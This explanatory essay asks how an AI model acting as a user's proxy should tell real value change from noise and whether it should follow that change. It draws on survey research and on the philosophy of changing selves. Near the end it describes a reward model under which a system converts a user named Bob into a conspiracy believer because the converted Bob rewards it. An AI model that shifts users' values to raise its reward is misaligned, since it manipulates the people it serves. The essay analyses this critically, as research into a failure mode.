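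Ana's job offers show why. When her career weight is near 0.39, the two jobs score almost the same, and a small shift in mood can change her choice. She might also be indifferent between them, and could pick A one day and B the next without any change in what she values. An assistant can't simply avoid these close comparisons, because they also reveal the most about where a person's decision boundary lies, as Boerstler and colleagues point out.

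### Steady answers and steady weights

Keswani and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. The first, response stability, is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who chose patient A in five out of six showings scores 83%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin for all six would average 66%, because six tosses usually don't split three and three. A score of 80% therefore indicates less consistency than it appears to.

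Model stability compares the decision rules that best fit a person's answers. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each session's choices, used the weights from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and counted how often the predictions matched. They then took out the agreement that chance would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

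If the two sets of weights agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

A person can be stable by one measure and unstable by the other. Ana would have kept picking job A for eighteen months while her career weight fell, whereas somebody whose career weight stayed at 0.39 throughout might have switched between the jobs every week. The researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

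| Answers | Fitted weights | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and relied more and more on its most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, but from a more complex starting rule |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in the rule |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

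Splitting at the median would label about half the participants unstable, however steady they were. The researchers measured each rule's complexity by its entropy, which is highest when all features count equally and zero when one feature decides everything. Entropy alone would not have shown Ana's change of mind, because weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same entropy as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. So the researchers also added up how much each feature's importance changed from one session to the next. This total rose most clearly in the group with unstable answers and weights, though it could not have fallen in any group because it is a running total.

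Fitted weights are noisy too, because 60 choices are not many for estimating eight weights. Boerstler and colleagues measured this noise by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions of these simulated choices agreed on only 88.6% of all possible comparisons. Models of the same real person in different sessions agreed on 79.6%, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. So more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would have appeared even if that person had been consistent.

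Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions. They may be right, but a person with fixed weights who sometimes answers at random would also fall short of a perfectly consistent simulation. It would be fairer to compare the real person with a simulated one who has fixed weights and wavers as often. The gap between agreement with oneself and agreement with strangers is also small partly because the models of different people drew on all their sessions, which made them less noisy than models built from one session.

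### What instability does to prediction

People whose answers and weights are unstable are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

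This gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since no model can predict a random answer, however recent its data. A better sign of change is error that grows with time. The researchers trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests. Real drift would produce that pattern and steady noise would not, but the pattern could also appear if participants got tired of the study and answered less carefully towards the end.

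### A procedure for one person

The kidney studies suggest a way for an assistant to check whether a surprising answer reflects a change of mind. It should start by repeating some questions within a session, reworded or reordered so that Ana doesn't just repeat her first answer from memory. A session in the larger kidney study took about 22 minutes, and few people's values change in that time. If Ana contradicts herself as often within a session as she does between this year and last, noise is enough to explain the difference between years. If she is consistent within each session but her answers differ between years, momentary wavering or misreading is unlikely to be the cause, though a mood that lasted a whole session still could be.

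To rule out a passing mood, the assistant has to ask in at least three separate sessions. With only two answers, it can't tell a stray answer from a lasting change. Vaisey and Kiley point out that with three, a lasting change will more often make the first or third answer the odd one out, whereas a stray answer is equally likely to be any of the three. The sessions should also be further apart than the two days in the kidney study, because a bad month at work would affect all the answers if the sessions were that close together.

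In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about six dilemmas in which an act would kill one person to save five, then repeated the questions one week and two weeks later. Between the first two sessions, 49% of ratings on a seven-point scale changed, and 14% crossed from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Most of these changes did not last. If a participant had changed a rating, the odds that they would change it again the following week were about three times those of someone who had not.

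Even three sessions leave a lot of doubt about one person. On Kiley and Vaisey's abortion question, only about 37 of the 257 people who switched their answer had really changed their minds. Suppose everyone else is equally likely to give either answer each time. Then the chance that a person has really changed rises slowly as the new answer repeats:

| Times in a row with the new answer | People still giving it | Share who really changed |
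|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 14% |
| 2 | 147 | 25% |
| 3 | about 92 | 40% |
| 4 | about 64 | 57% |

The last two rows are projections. Fewer repeats would be enough where real changes are more common, as with the weight a person in her late twenties gives to family. But on a question like this, an assistant that rewrites the model after one repeat would usually be wrong.

To rule out a close call, the assistant can use Ana's old weights to predict a range of new choices and look at where the predictions fail. If they fail only when two jobs score nearly the same, she is probably wavering. If she turns down jobs that score much higher under her old weights, and those jobs are always good for her career and bad for her family, her weights have probably changed. The assistant can also fit new weights to her recent choices and check whether they differ from the old ones by more than fitting noise.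 To estimate that noise, it can simulate a person who has Ana's old weights and wavers as often as she does, then fit weights to that person's choices in the same way.

Finally, the assistant should ask Ana why she chose differently. She may have misread the question, or learned that the company offering job A is about to close, in which case her values haven't changed. Her answer might also explain a puzzle that can't be explained from her choices alone.

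### Fatigue or a clearer view

The people with stable answers in the larger kidney study ended up with simpler rules than they started with. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have been tired and concentrated on one or two features to get through 60 comparisons. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, as people often do with an unfamiliar question. A model should keep the earlier, fuller weights if the participants were tired, but adopt the later ones if they were working out what mattered to them.

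A participant who stops paying attention to a patient's working hours makes the same choices whether she is tired or has decided that a patient's job is irrelevant, and the fitted weight on working hours falls to zero in both cases. More sessions of the same kind won't distinguish the two, since fatigue and conviction can both last. Even if the assistant knew that the change was real, it would still have to decide whether to follow it.

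Keswani and colleagues therefore call for researchers to collect people's reasons along with their choices, but their own data give some reason for caution. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the ratings matched the fitted weights least well among the people with the most stable answers. These people said they had considered more features than their choices reflected. When participants ranked the features instead, the groups did not differ significantly, so it may be better to ask Ana which of two things matters more, rather than how much each one matters.

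People can also give good reasons for views they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers people had just given on a paper survey of moral opinions. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said. If an assistant misrecorded Ana's answer and asked her to explain it, she might well give reasons for the wrong answer.

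Asking people for their reasons can also change their views. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation by several of the same researchers, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when asked to explain their view. The new views may be better, but to learn what Ana thought before the conversation, an assistant should collect her choices before asking for her reasons.

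Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested how many changes in ratings people could attribute to reasons. In the third session, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These participants accounted for only 16 to 19% of the changes in ratings, and even that may overestimate the share made for reasons, because it includes their changes on dilemmas they hadn't reconsidered. Some of those who reported a change of mind had not changed any of their ratings.

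A stated reason is more useful if the assistant treats it as a prediction. If Ana says she now wants to be home in the evenings, the assistant can expect her to turn down a well-paid job with a lot of travel but still accept a demanding one that ends at five. It can ask her about both jobs some weeks later, without reminding her of what she said. To check for fatigue, it can ask only a few questions, early in the day. If she again considers the features she had stopped using, she was probably tired when she ignored them. If she still ignores them and her choices fit the reason she gave, the assistant has good grounds to treat the simpler rule as her own.

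## Life events as a reason to check again

Finding out whether Ana has changed her mind takes several sessions spread over weeks, so the assistant needs a good reason to begin. A life event, such as having a baby, moving abroad or falling seriously ill, is a good reason only if people's values change more after it than they would have changed anyway, and often no one has made that comparison.

### Small events and ordinary fluctuation

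Li and colleagues collected data on everyday events for HorizonBench, their test of whether AI models keep up with a user's changing preferences. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, which produced 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 preferences, including spicy food, crowded places and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then picked and rated six preferences that it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

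The researchers had full ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved, and the result depends on how far a rating has to move:

| Smallest move counted | Share of events followed by a change |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The one-point figure is no evidence that events matter. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their moral dilemmas after a week, 49% of ratings changed with no event involved. If six ratings each had a 49% chance of changing, independently of the others, the probability that two to five of them would change is 87%.

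The three-point figure, which Li and colleagues use in their benchmark, is harder to judge. Noise alone would produce this figure if each rating had about a 13% chance of moving three points in two weeks. Suppose the questions are as noisy as the Dutch values survey, which has a reliability of 0.54. Noise then explains nearly all of the 17.5% if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, but about one percentage point of it if the standard deviation is 1.2.

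The dataset could settle whether the events caused the changes, because participants rated the 52 regular preferences whether or not anything had happened to them, and some of the planned events fell through. If ratings moved as much after a cancelled event as after a real one, the events had no effect. But Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their calculation and did not report a comparison with ordinary fluctuation. The 17.5% is therefore the share of events followed by a large change, and the share that caused one may be much smaller.

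The participants were also unusual. Nearly all were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect, so their other preferences probably changed less.

### Serious events and firm views

Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, studied more serious events over a longer period. They followed 5,726 Dutch people who had an advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care a person wants if they can no longer say so themselves. Of these, 4,463 belonged to a right-to-die association and 1,263 to a Christian patients' association. The researchers sent questionnaires every 18 months from 2005 to 2011. In the last four, they asked whether the person had experienced an event such as a change in health, a death,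 a birth or a new partner, and if so, whether it had changed their views about the end of life.

In every round, about 97 to 98% of those who answered said their views were the same or had become stronger. Between 0.4 and 1.6% said their views had changed, and another 1 to 2% were in doubt. In the 2007 survey, 63% of the right-to-die members reported at least one life event. An assistant that interviewed people again after every event would have approached 63 of every 100 members within 18 months and found about one who said their views had changed.

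Van Wijmen and colleagues' study can't support its conclusion that life events are unrelated to unstable preferences. They asked only people who had been through an event whether their views had changed, so they had no comparison group. They also relied on people to notice their own changes, which people don't always do. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* reports that over 13 years, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed that they cared less.

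Changes to people's directives suggest that more of them changed their views than said so. In 2007, 22 members of a right-to-die group who had been through an event said their views had changed, but 198 had altered their directive or written a new one. Some of these changes may have been practical, such as naming a different representative. The death of a loved one raised the odds of altering a directive by about 30%, after the researchers adjusted for age, health and other factors.

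Only 7% of Dutch people have an advance directive, and those who write one have probably thought about the subject more than most. The study is good evidence that firm, considered views usually stay the same after a bereavement or an illness, but it provides little evidence about how Ana weighs career against family.

### Choosing an event or being changed by it

Police officers might value rules more than other people do because the job taught them to, or because people who already valued rules applied. A single survey of serving officers can't separate these explanations. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues did so in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* by measuring people's values at the start of a new stage of life and again later.

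They first studied 39 police trainees in England. In their second week of training, before working alongside experienced officers, the trainees already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other British people their age. Nine months later, none of these values had changed significantly, though a study with so few people could have missed a small change. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. The trainees' scores for security correlated only 0.12 between the two surveys, compared with about 0.58 over a year in the Dutch panel. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some trainees and less important to others.

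University students showed the same pattern of selection. At the start of their degrees, 131 psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than 65 business students did. Neither group's average on these values had changed significantly by the third year. The researchers also surveyed 107 prospective psychology and business students 8 to 11 months before their courses began and found the same differences between the two groups.

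Migration did change people's values. Bardi and colleagues surveyed 151 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain, then 9 and 18 months after that. The new arrivals already differed from people in Poland on six of the eight values where the researchers expected a difference, always in the direction of British values. Over the next 18 months, a measure of the overall difference between their values and British people's fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But their self-direction began close to the British average and ended well above it, so they were not simply copying their neighbours.

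Bardi and colleagues think that whether an event changes someone's values depends on how many areas of life it affects. A police recruit who loves independence can still pursue it at weekends, but a migrant has a new job, home, language and circle of friends at once. An earlier paper, *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009), supports this. It found that people's values changed more if they had been through more life-changing events, and that age made little difference once events were taken into account.

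An event that someone chose can be worth a check even if it didn't change their values, because the choice is evidence of what they valued beforehand. If the assistant's model of Ana gives career a weight of 0.5 and she accepts a promotion, she has done what the model predicted. If she turns it down and moves to be near her parents, her values may have changed months earlier, leaving the model out of date without the assistant noticing. A surprising choice is therefore a better reason to ask than an expected one.

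### Having children

Becoming a parent is directly relevant to Ana's weights. *Attitudes to work and parenthood*, based on three surveys of young adults in Sweden, found that forming a couple and having children moved people's attitudes to parenthood and to work in opposite directions. *How Entry into Parenthood Shapes Gender Role Attitudes* (Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues, 2017) found that in Britain, women's views on gender roles became more traditional after a first child, while men's did not change on average.

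PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* also reports a selection effect, in which women who went on to have children already cared less about status before the first birth than women who did not. If the assistant compared Ana with childless women after the birth, it would wrongly attribute this earlier difference to motherhood. It might also be better to ask about her values when she starts planning a family than to wait for the child.

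Some effects of life events seem to come late. The University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents environmental concerns* reports that German graduates with children of primary-school age worried more about the environment and the climate than they had before becoming parents. A single interview in the baby's first year could miss this change.

An event can also change one part of a person's outlook and not the rest. Keskintürk found no substantial effect of parenthood or divorce on a wide range of political views, so a new baby is a poor reason to ask Ana about taxes again. That result doesn't show whether people reweigh work, money and family after a divorce, so the assistant has to ask.

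### Illness, war and how long a change lasts

*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* cites studies that found that people's values changed after the diagnosis of a serious illness, the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, the September 11 attacks and a military mission in Afghanistan. People generally don't choose to become seriously ill or experience a terrorist attack, so selection is less of a concern than with jobs or migration.

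The greater worry is that the change won't last. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments, explains that an event can bring a value to mind and make it seem more important for a while. Someone who rates the importance of safety the day after an attack will probably rate it higher than usual. According to the review, lasting change is more likely when an event is gradual and repeated, because the person then has to rebuild habits and views around it. Migration and raising a child fit that description better than a single shock. The assistant may need to know at once how Ana feels after a frightening diagnosis, but it should ask again a few months later before it changes her weights.

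### Why people can't say in advance how they will change

Ana may not be able to tell the assistant beforehand how a child or a move would change her priorities. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people are bad at predicting such changes. Across several studies with more than 19,000 adults in total, people of all ages remembered changing a lot but expected to change little from then on.

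In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten of Schwartz's values were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. The remembered change was larger, and although the gap narrowed with age, it persisted among people over 50.

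A smaller experiment measured the mistake in dollars. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play that week.

The psychologist Christian Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers never followed anyone to see how much they changed, so people may have overestimated their past change instead of underestimating their future change. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Ana thinks her career rating is equally likely to rise or fall by a point, her best single prediction is that it will stay the same. A former favourite band may also have lost its appeal because it has since made bad albums, not because the person's taste changed.

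Quoidbach and colleagues answered some of this. The gap remained when they asked people how much they had changed and would change "as a person", without asking in what direction. They also compared their personality results with a separate panel that had tested the same people about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, almost the same as between people's current and remembered personalities (0.51), but lower than between their current and predicted ones (0.65). The researchers took this to mean that people remembered their past personalities accurately but mispredicted their future ones.

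But the panel's figure of 0.52 includes measurement noise from two separate sittings, whereas people gave their current and predicted answers in a single sitting. If the panel's questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for noise would raise the figure to 0.65, and the predictions would look about right. The researchers had no panel data on values to compare with the predictions.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students for a year and 203 students for the four months around their graduation. On average, participants' answers about their personality and values changed more than they had predicted, and more than they later remembered. Noise inflates this result too, because it adds to the apparent change whichever way an answer moves. Participants also expected to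 improve more than they did, mainly because few of them foresaw getting worse, and noise can't explain this as easily. Ana, for example, may be able to imagine becoming more generous but not becoming more anxious about money.

The illusion isn't universal either. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less in the future than they had in the past, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

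Economists describe a related error called projection bias, in which people let their present tastes leak into their predictions of future ones. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin set out a simple model of it in 2003. Applied to one of Ana's weights, it gives:

predicted weight = (1 − α) × future weight + α × present weight

She foresees her future weight perfectly if α is 0 and assumes that nothing will change if α is 1. Ana's career weight is 0.5 now and will be 0.2 in four years. With α at 0.5, she predicts 0.35, which is too high but still below the boundary of 0.39, so she correctly foresees that she will prefer job B. With α at 0.7, she predicts 0.41 and commits to job A. Her prediction leads her to the wrong job whenever α is above about 0.63.

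The HorizonBench participants predicted their own ratings for every later survey, so their data could show how strong this bias is for everyday preferences. Biased predictions would be too close to participants' current ratings.

The present taste in the formula can be temporary, so a bad week at work is an especially poor time to ask Ana what she will want in four years. Her forecast is still worth recording because it shows what she hopes for and which changes would surprise her. But the assistant shouldn't use the forecast to adjust her weights, or skip a later check because she was sure she would feel the same.

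### When to ask

These events are worth a fresh interview about Ana's priorities:

- She moves to another country, or something else changes her work, home and friends together. The Polish migrants' values were still moving between the second and third surveys, 9 and 18 months after the first, so one interview on arrival is not enough.
- She has a first child. The assistant should ask again when the child is at school, and could start when she begins planning a family.
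- She receives a serious diagnosis, or lives through a war or disaster. Answers from the first weeks should count as provisional.
- She makes a major choice that her old weights would not have predicted.

For these, one question is enough unless the answer is surprising:

- She starts a job or a course that fits what the model already says about her. The assistant can ask whether it has changed what she wants from work.
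- Someone close to her dies, or her health gets worse. It can ask whether any instructions she has written down still stand.
- She divorces or finds a new partner. It can ask whether work and family still matter to her in the same proportions, and arrange an interview if she has also had to move or change jobs.
- A crisis dominates the news but barely touches her own life. The question should be about the issue in the news, since her broader priorities have probably not moved.

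Other changes come with no event to prompt a question:

- Values drift slowly even in years when nothing much happens, especially before the forties.
- Views on an issue can move with public debate.
- A past event can go on working for years, as parenthood seems to with concern about the environment.

An assistant that checks only after life events will miss all of these, so it also needs to check from time to time when nothing has happened.

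## Deciding which changes the model should follow

Suppose the assistant has questioned Ana in several sessions over some months and concluded that her priorities really have changed, to 0.2 for career and 0.5 for family. It still has to decide whether to update the model, because even a real change may be one that a proxy shouldn't act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't honour both requests, even though both are hers.

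*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. If two people reach the same opinion, one by thinking it over and the other because somebody deceived her, only the first person's change is legitimate.

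### How the change came about

When people change their values because they have learned something, a model should normally follow the change, because they now have reasons they lacked before. This moral learning can come from a plain fact. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention their earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed their educational preferences. It can also come from noticing an inconsistency, as when a man who opposes cruelty to animals realises that his eggs come from caged hens. Reflection can have the same effect, as it did for two participants in the kidney research who changed their minds while explaining their views. Wider experience can also change people's values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, suggests that a serious diagnosis can let people see society from outside its norm of health.

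A new fact doesn't always require new weights, though. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only her body has changed. Similarly, if Ana learns that job A involves constant travel, the assistant should lower the job's family score from 3 to perhaps 1 and keep her weight on family the same.

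Other changes are adaptations to circumstances. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job and expects police work to make her value conformity more. The real police recruits whom Bardi and colleagues followed showed no such shift on average in nine months, but the Polish migrants did adapt. Adapting can be sensible, but it is more troubling if the circumstances are unfair. If Ana's employer never promotes mothers, she may stop wanting promotion because it hurts to want something she can't have.

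A passing state changes what someone wants, but only for minutes or days. In Pettigrew's example, he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want thirty. After he logs off, he will again think five would have been best. An assistant that checked his preferences only while he was online would get them wrong for the rest of the day.

In manipulation, someone else changes a person's values by getting around their judgement. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child he doesn't want. He adopts, comes to love the child, and is glad when he finds out what the government did. His love is real, which makes this case hard for the theories below.

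### The present self and the earlier self

The simplest rule is to follow the person as she is now. This makes sense for Ana, who will have to do the job and can say what she wants. But under this rule the model must also follow the current wants of the man who is still scrolling and of anyone a manipulator has already won over. Some philosophers answer that such wants don't come from the "true self". That answer may work for temptation, where the old preference returns within the hour, but it works badly for parenthood, because a mother's new priorities are as much hers as her old ones.

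The best-known argument for honoring an earlier self's wishes comes from a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, who is a socialist, will inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as gone. In middle age he does ask, but she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older man can't release her from it.

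Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* for the view of persons behind the story, in which a person's identity over time consists of physical and psychological continuity. This continuity comes in degrees, so someone who has changed enough may count as a different self. But the view also weakens the young man's claim. Parfit holds that past commitments bind people less as the psychological connection fades, so the older man has some ground for saying he never agreed to give up his land.

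Ana's situation differs from the nobleman's because she never asked the assistant to hold out against her later wishes, so continuing to use her old weights isn't loyalty. Pettigrew also objects in general to plans that bind a person for life. Anyone who could make such a plan at twenty would choose the one that best suited a twenty-year-old, and would then have to follow it at fifty.

### Giving every self a say

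Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a corporate entity made up of different selves with different values. When one of them has to choose, it should use a weighted average of what past, present and future selves would think of each outcome. Here are Ana's jobs under her old weights, her new weights and an equal average of the two:

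| Whose weights | Career | Family | Environment | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Ana | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6.60 | 5.60 | A |
| New Ana | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.80 | 6.50 | B |
| Equal average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 5.70 | 6.05 | B |

To reverse the result, old Ana needs a larger say. Call her share *p*. She prefers job A by 1.0 point, and new Ana prefers job B by 1.7, so job A wins if:

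1.0 × *p* > 1.7 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.63

Whether she gets that much depends on how the assistant divides the shares. Suppose Ana held her old weights for ten years and then changed suddenly. If each year counts equally, the assistant would keep recommending job A until she had held the new weights for nearly six years. Adding a future self with the same values as new Ana would strengthen the case for job B, but the assistant can only guess what that self will want.

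The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to both selves. Job B wins the equal average only because new Ana's preference is stronger. If each self had one vote, the result would be a tie. Making both sets of weights add up to 1 doesn't prove that the two selves care equally about their work, and no questionnaire can compare them directly, because they never exist at the same time.

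Pettigrew uses the case of Blandine to explain why past selves should count even after a person has given up their values. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, then became interested in particle physics instead. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to study so that she could support herself while making music, and those studies have now earned her a place to study physics. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours and gave up her hobbies for Roshni's education. It is reasonable for Roshni to consider her late grandmother's wishes when she decides whether to go to university. Pettigrew goes further and argues that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves has an obligation to give their preferences some weight.

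One objection is that Roshni's grandmother never changed her mind, while Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is a series of selves, each earlier self also kept its values for as long as it existed. This won't convince readers who think of Blandine as one woman who changed her mind. Another objection comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people can't throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew points out that Nozick mainly objects to enforcing such debts, and that nearly every political system enforces some.

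For a proxy, the important question is whether to enforce what Blandine may owe her past selves. She can weigh any such obligation herself when she decides. If her assistant quietly gave her past selves a 30% share, it would be enforcing the obligation without asking her.

### What the person would endorse on reflection

Another approach is to ask which values the person would approve of on careful reflection. In its simplest form, the assistant asks Ana whether she would rather be someone who puts family first or someone who puts career first. But as Pettigrew points out, these higher-order preferences tend to change along with the others. He now prefers his child-free values, but would prefer a parent's values if he adopted a child. It is also unclear why a higher-order preference should override a lower-order one.

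A more ambitious version appeals to an idealised self. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put a person in that state and ask her what she wants. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be all-knowing. A language model can write what a wiser Ana might say, but that would be a prediction by the same model whose accuracy is in doubt.

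A more practical test comes from the literature on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people are happy with it, "as judged by themselves", once they know how it worked. The adoption case passes this test despite the government's sinister methods, because the nudge gave the new father the values by which he now approves of it. Sunstein himself raised this problem, together with the philosopher L. A. Paul. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew tries to replace the test using his averaging account, under which the new father would not be the only judge.

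### Choices that change the chooser

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about decisions that a person can't make by consulting her values. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to find out who she would become.

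Pettigrew replies that not knowing your future values is just another kind of uncertainty. You can estimate how likely you are to end up with each set of values, partly from what happened to other people, and choose accordingly. Paul objects that a decision based on other people's statistics isn't authentically your own. Whether or not Paul is right about people deciding for themselves, the objection is especially strong when a proxy decides for them. Panel data may show that most new parents come to care less about status, but an assistant that turned down a promotion for Ana on those grounds would be acting on values she doesn't yet have and may never have.

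In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can change their values rationally by working at it. For example, a student takes a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in the music worth loving, although it still bores her. Her reasons are "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she can't yet fully see. For Callard, the later self who appreciates the music has authority over the earlier one, because the earlier self is trying to become her.

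This doesn't cover changes that nobody set out to make, such as Ana's slow shift from career to family. A recruit to a cult may also work hard to become a believer and later pity her former self, so effort alone can't make a change legitimate. It also matters whether she could consider other options along the way and whether she could have stopped.

Callard's idea still shows that the rule of following the present self is incomplete. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care slightly less about it. He expects that spending more time with his friend Gail, who seems to him to strike the right balance, would change him. A proxy that scored Giang's evenings by his present weights would recommend that he spend the evening at home with a serious book rather than with Gail. The proxy should record his aspiration separately, help him act on it, and leave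 his weights alone until he has changed.

### A formal model of changing values

Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an AI system can change the values it is trying to satisfy. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. In their dynamic-reward version, the person also has a changeable cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change both the world and θ. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Ana's choice of job is ambiguous in this way.

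In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. At each step, the original Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the content at −100. The believer rates being left alone at −100 and being shown the content at 100. If the system adds up the ratings that Bob gives at the time, the totals are:

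| Number of steps | Always leave him alone | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have hated the idea. Pettigrew's averaging doesn't protect him either. If the original Bob and two later selves count equally, showing him the content gets an average score of 33, and leaving him alone gets 10. The original Bob would need at least 45% of the weight to prevent the change.

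Carroll and colleagues argue that even accurate ratings don't establish that converting Bob is best for him, because that conclusion assumes a point is worth the same to both Bobs. Averaging Ana's scores made the same assumption. The original Bob could exaggerate his dislike to keep the system away, but the believer could exaggerate in return, and each could keep outdoing the other.

They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose values judge each step:

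| Notion | Whose values count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converted, over three or more steps | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted, even in one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone, but kept a believer if he starts as one | Lock-in |
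| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Can still push people into lives they will dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Left alone | Rules out welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Left alone, but kept a believer if he already is one | Clickbait still pays |
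| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

A value model that nobody updates works like initial reward, scoring every outcome by the values the person started with. This can do harm even if it doesn't stop the person's values from changing. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. The best policy by his initial values is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even while he rates every step at −10. Updating the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has turned Bob into a believer, he will ask for more of the same each time it checks his values. A fully up-to-date model can therefore be an accurate record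 of values that the system itself produced.

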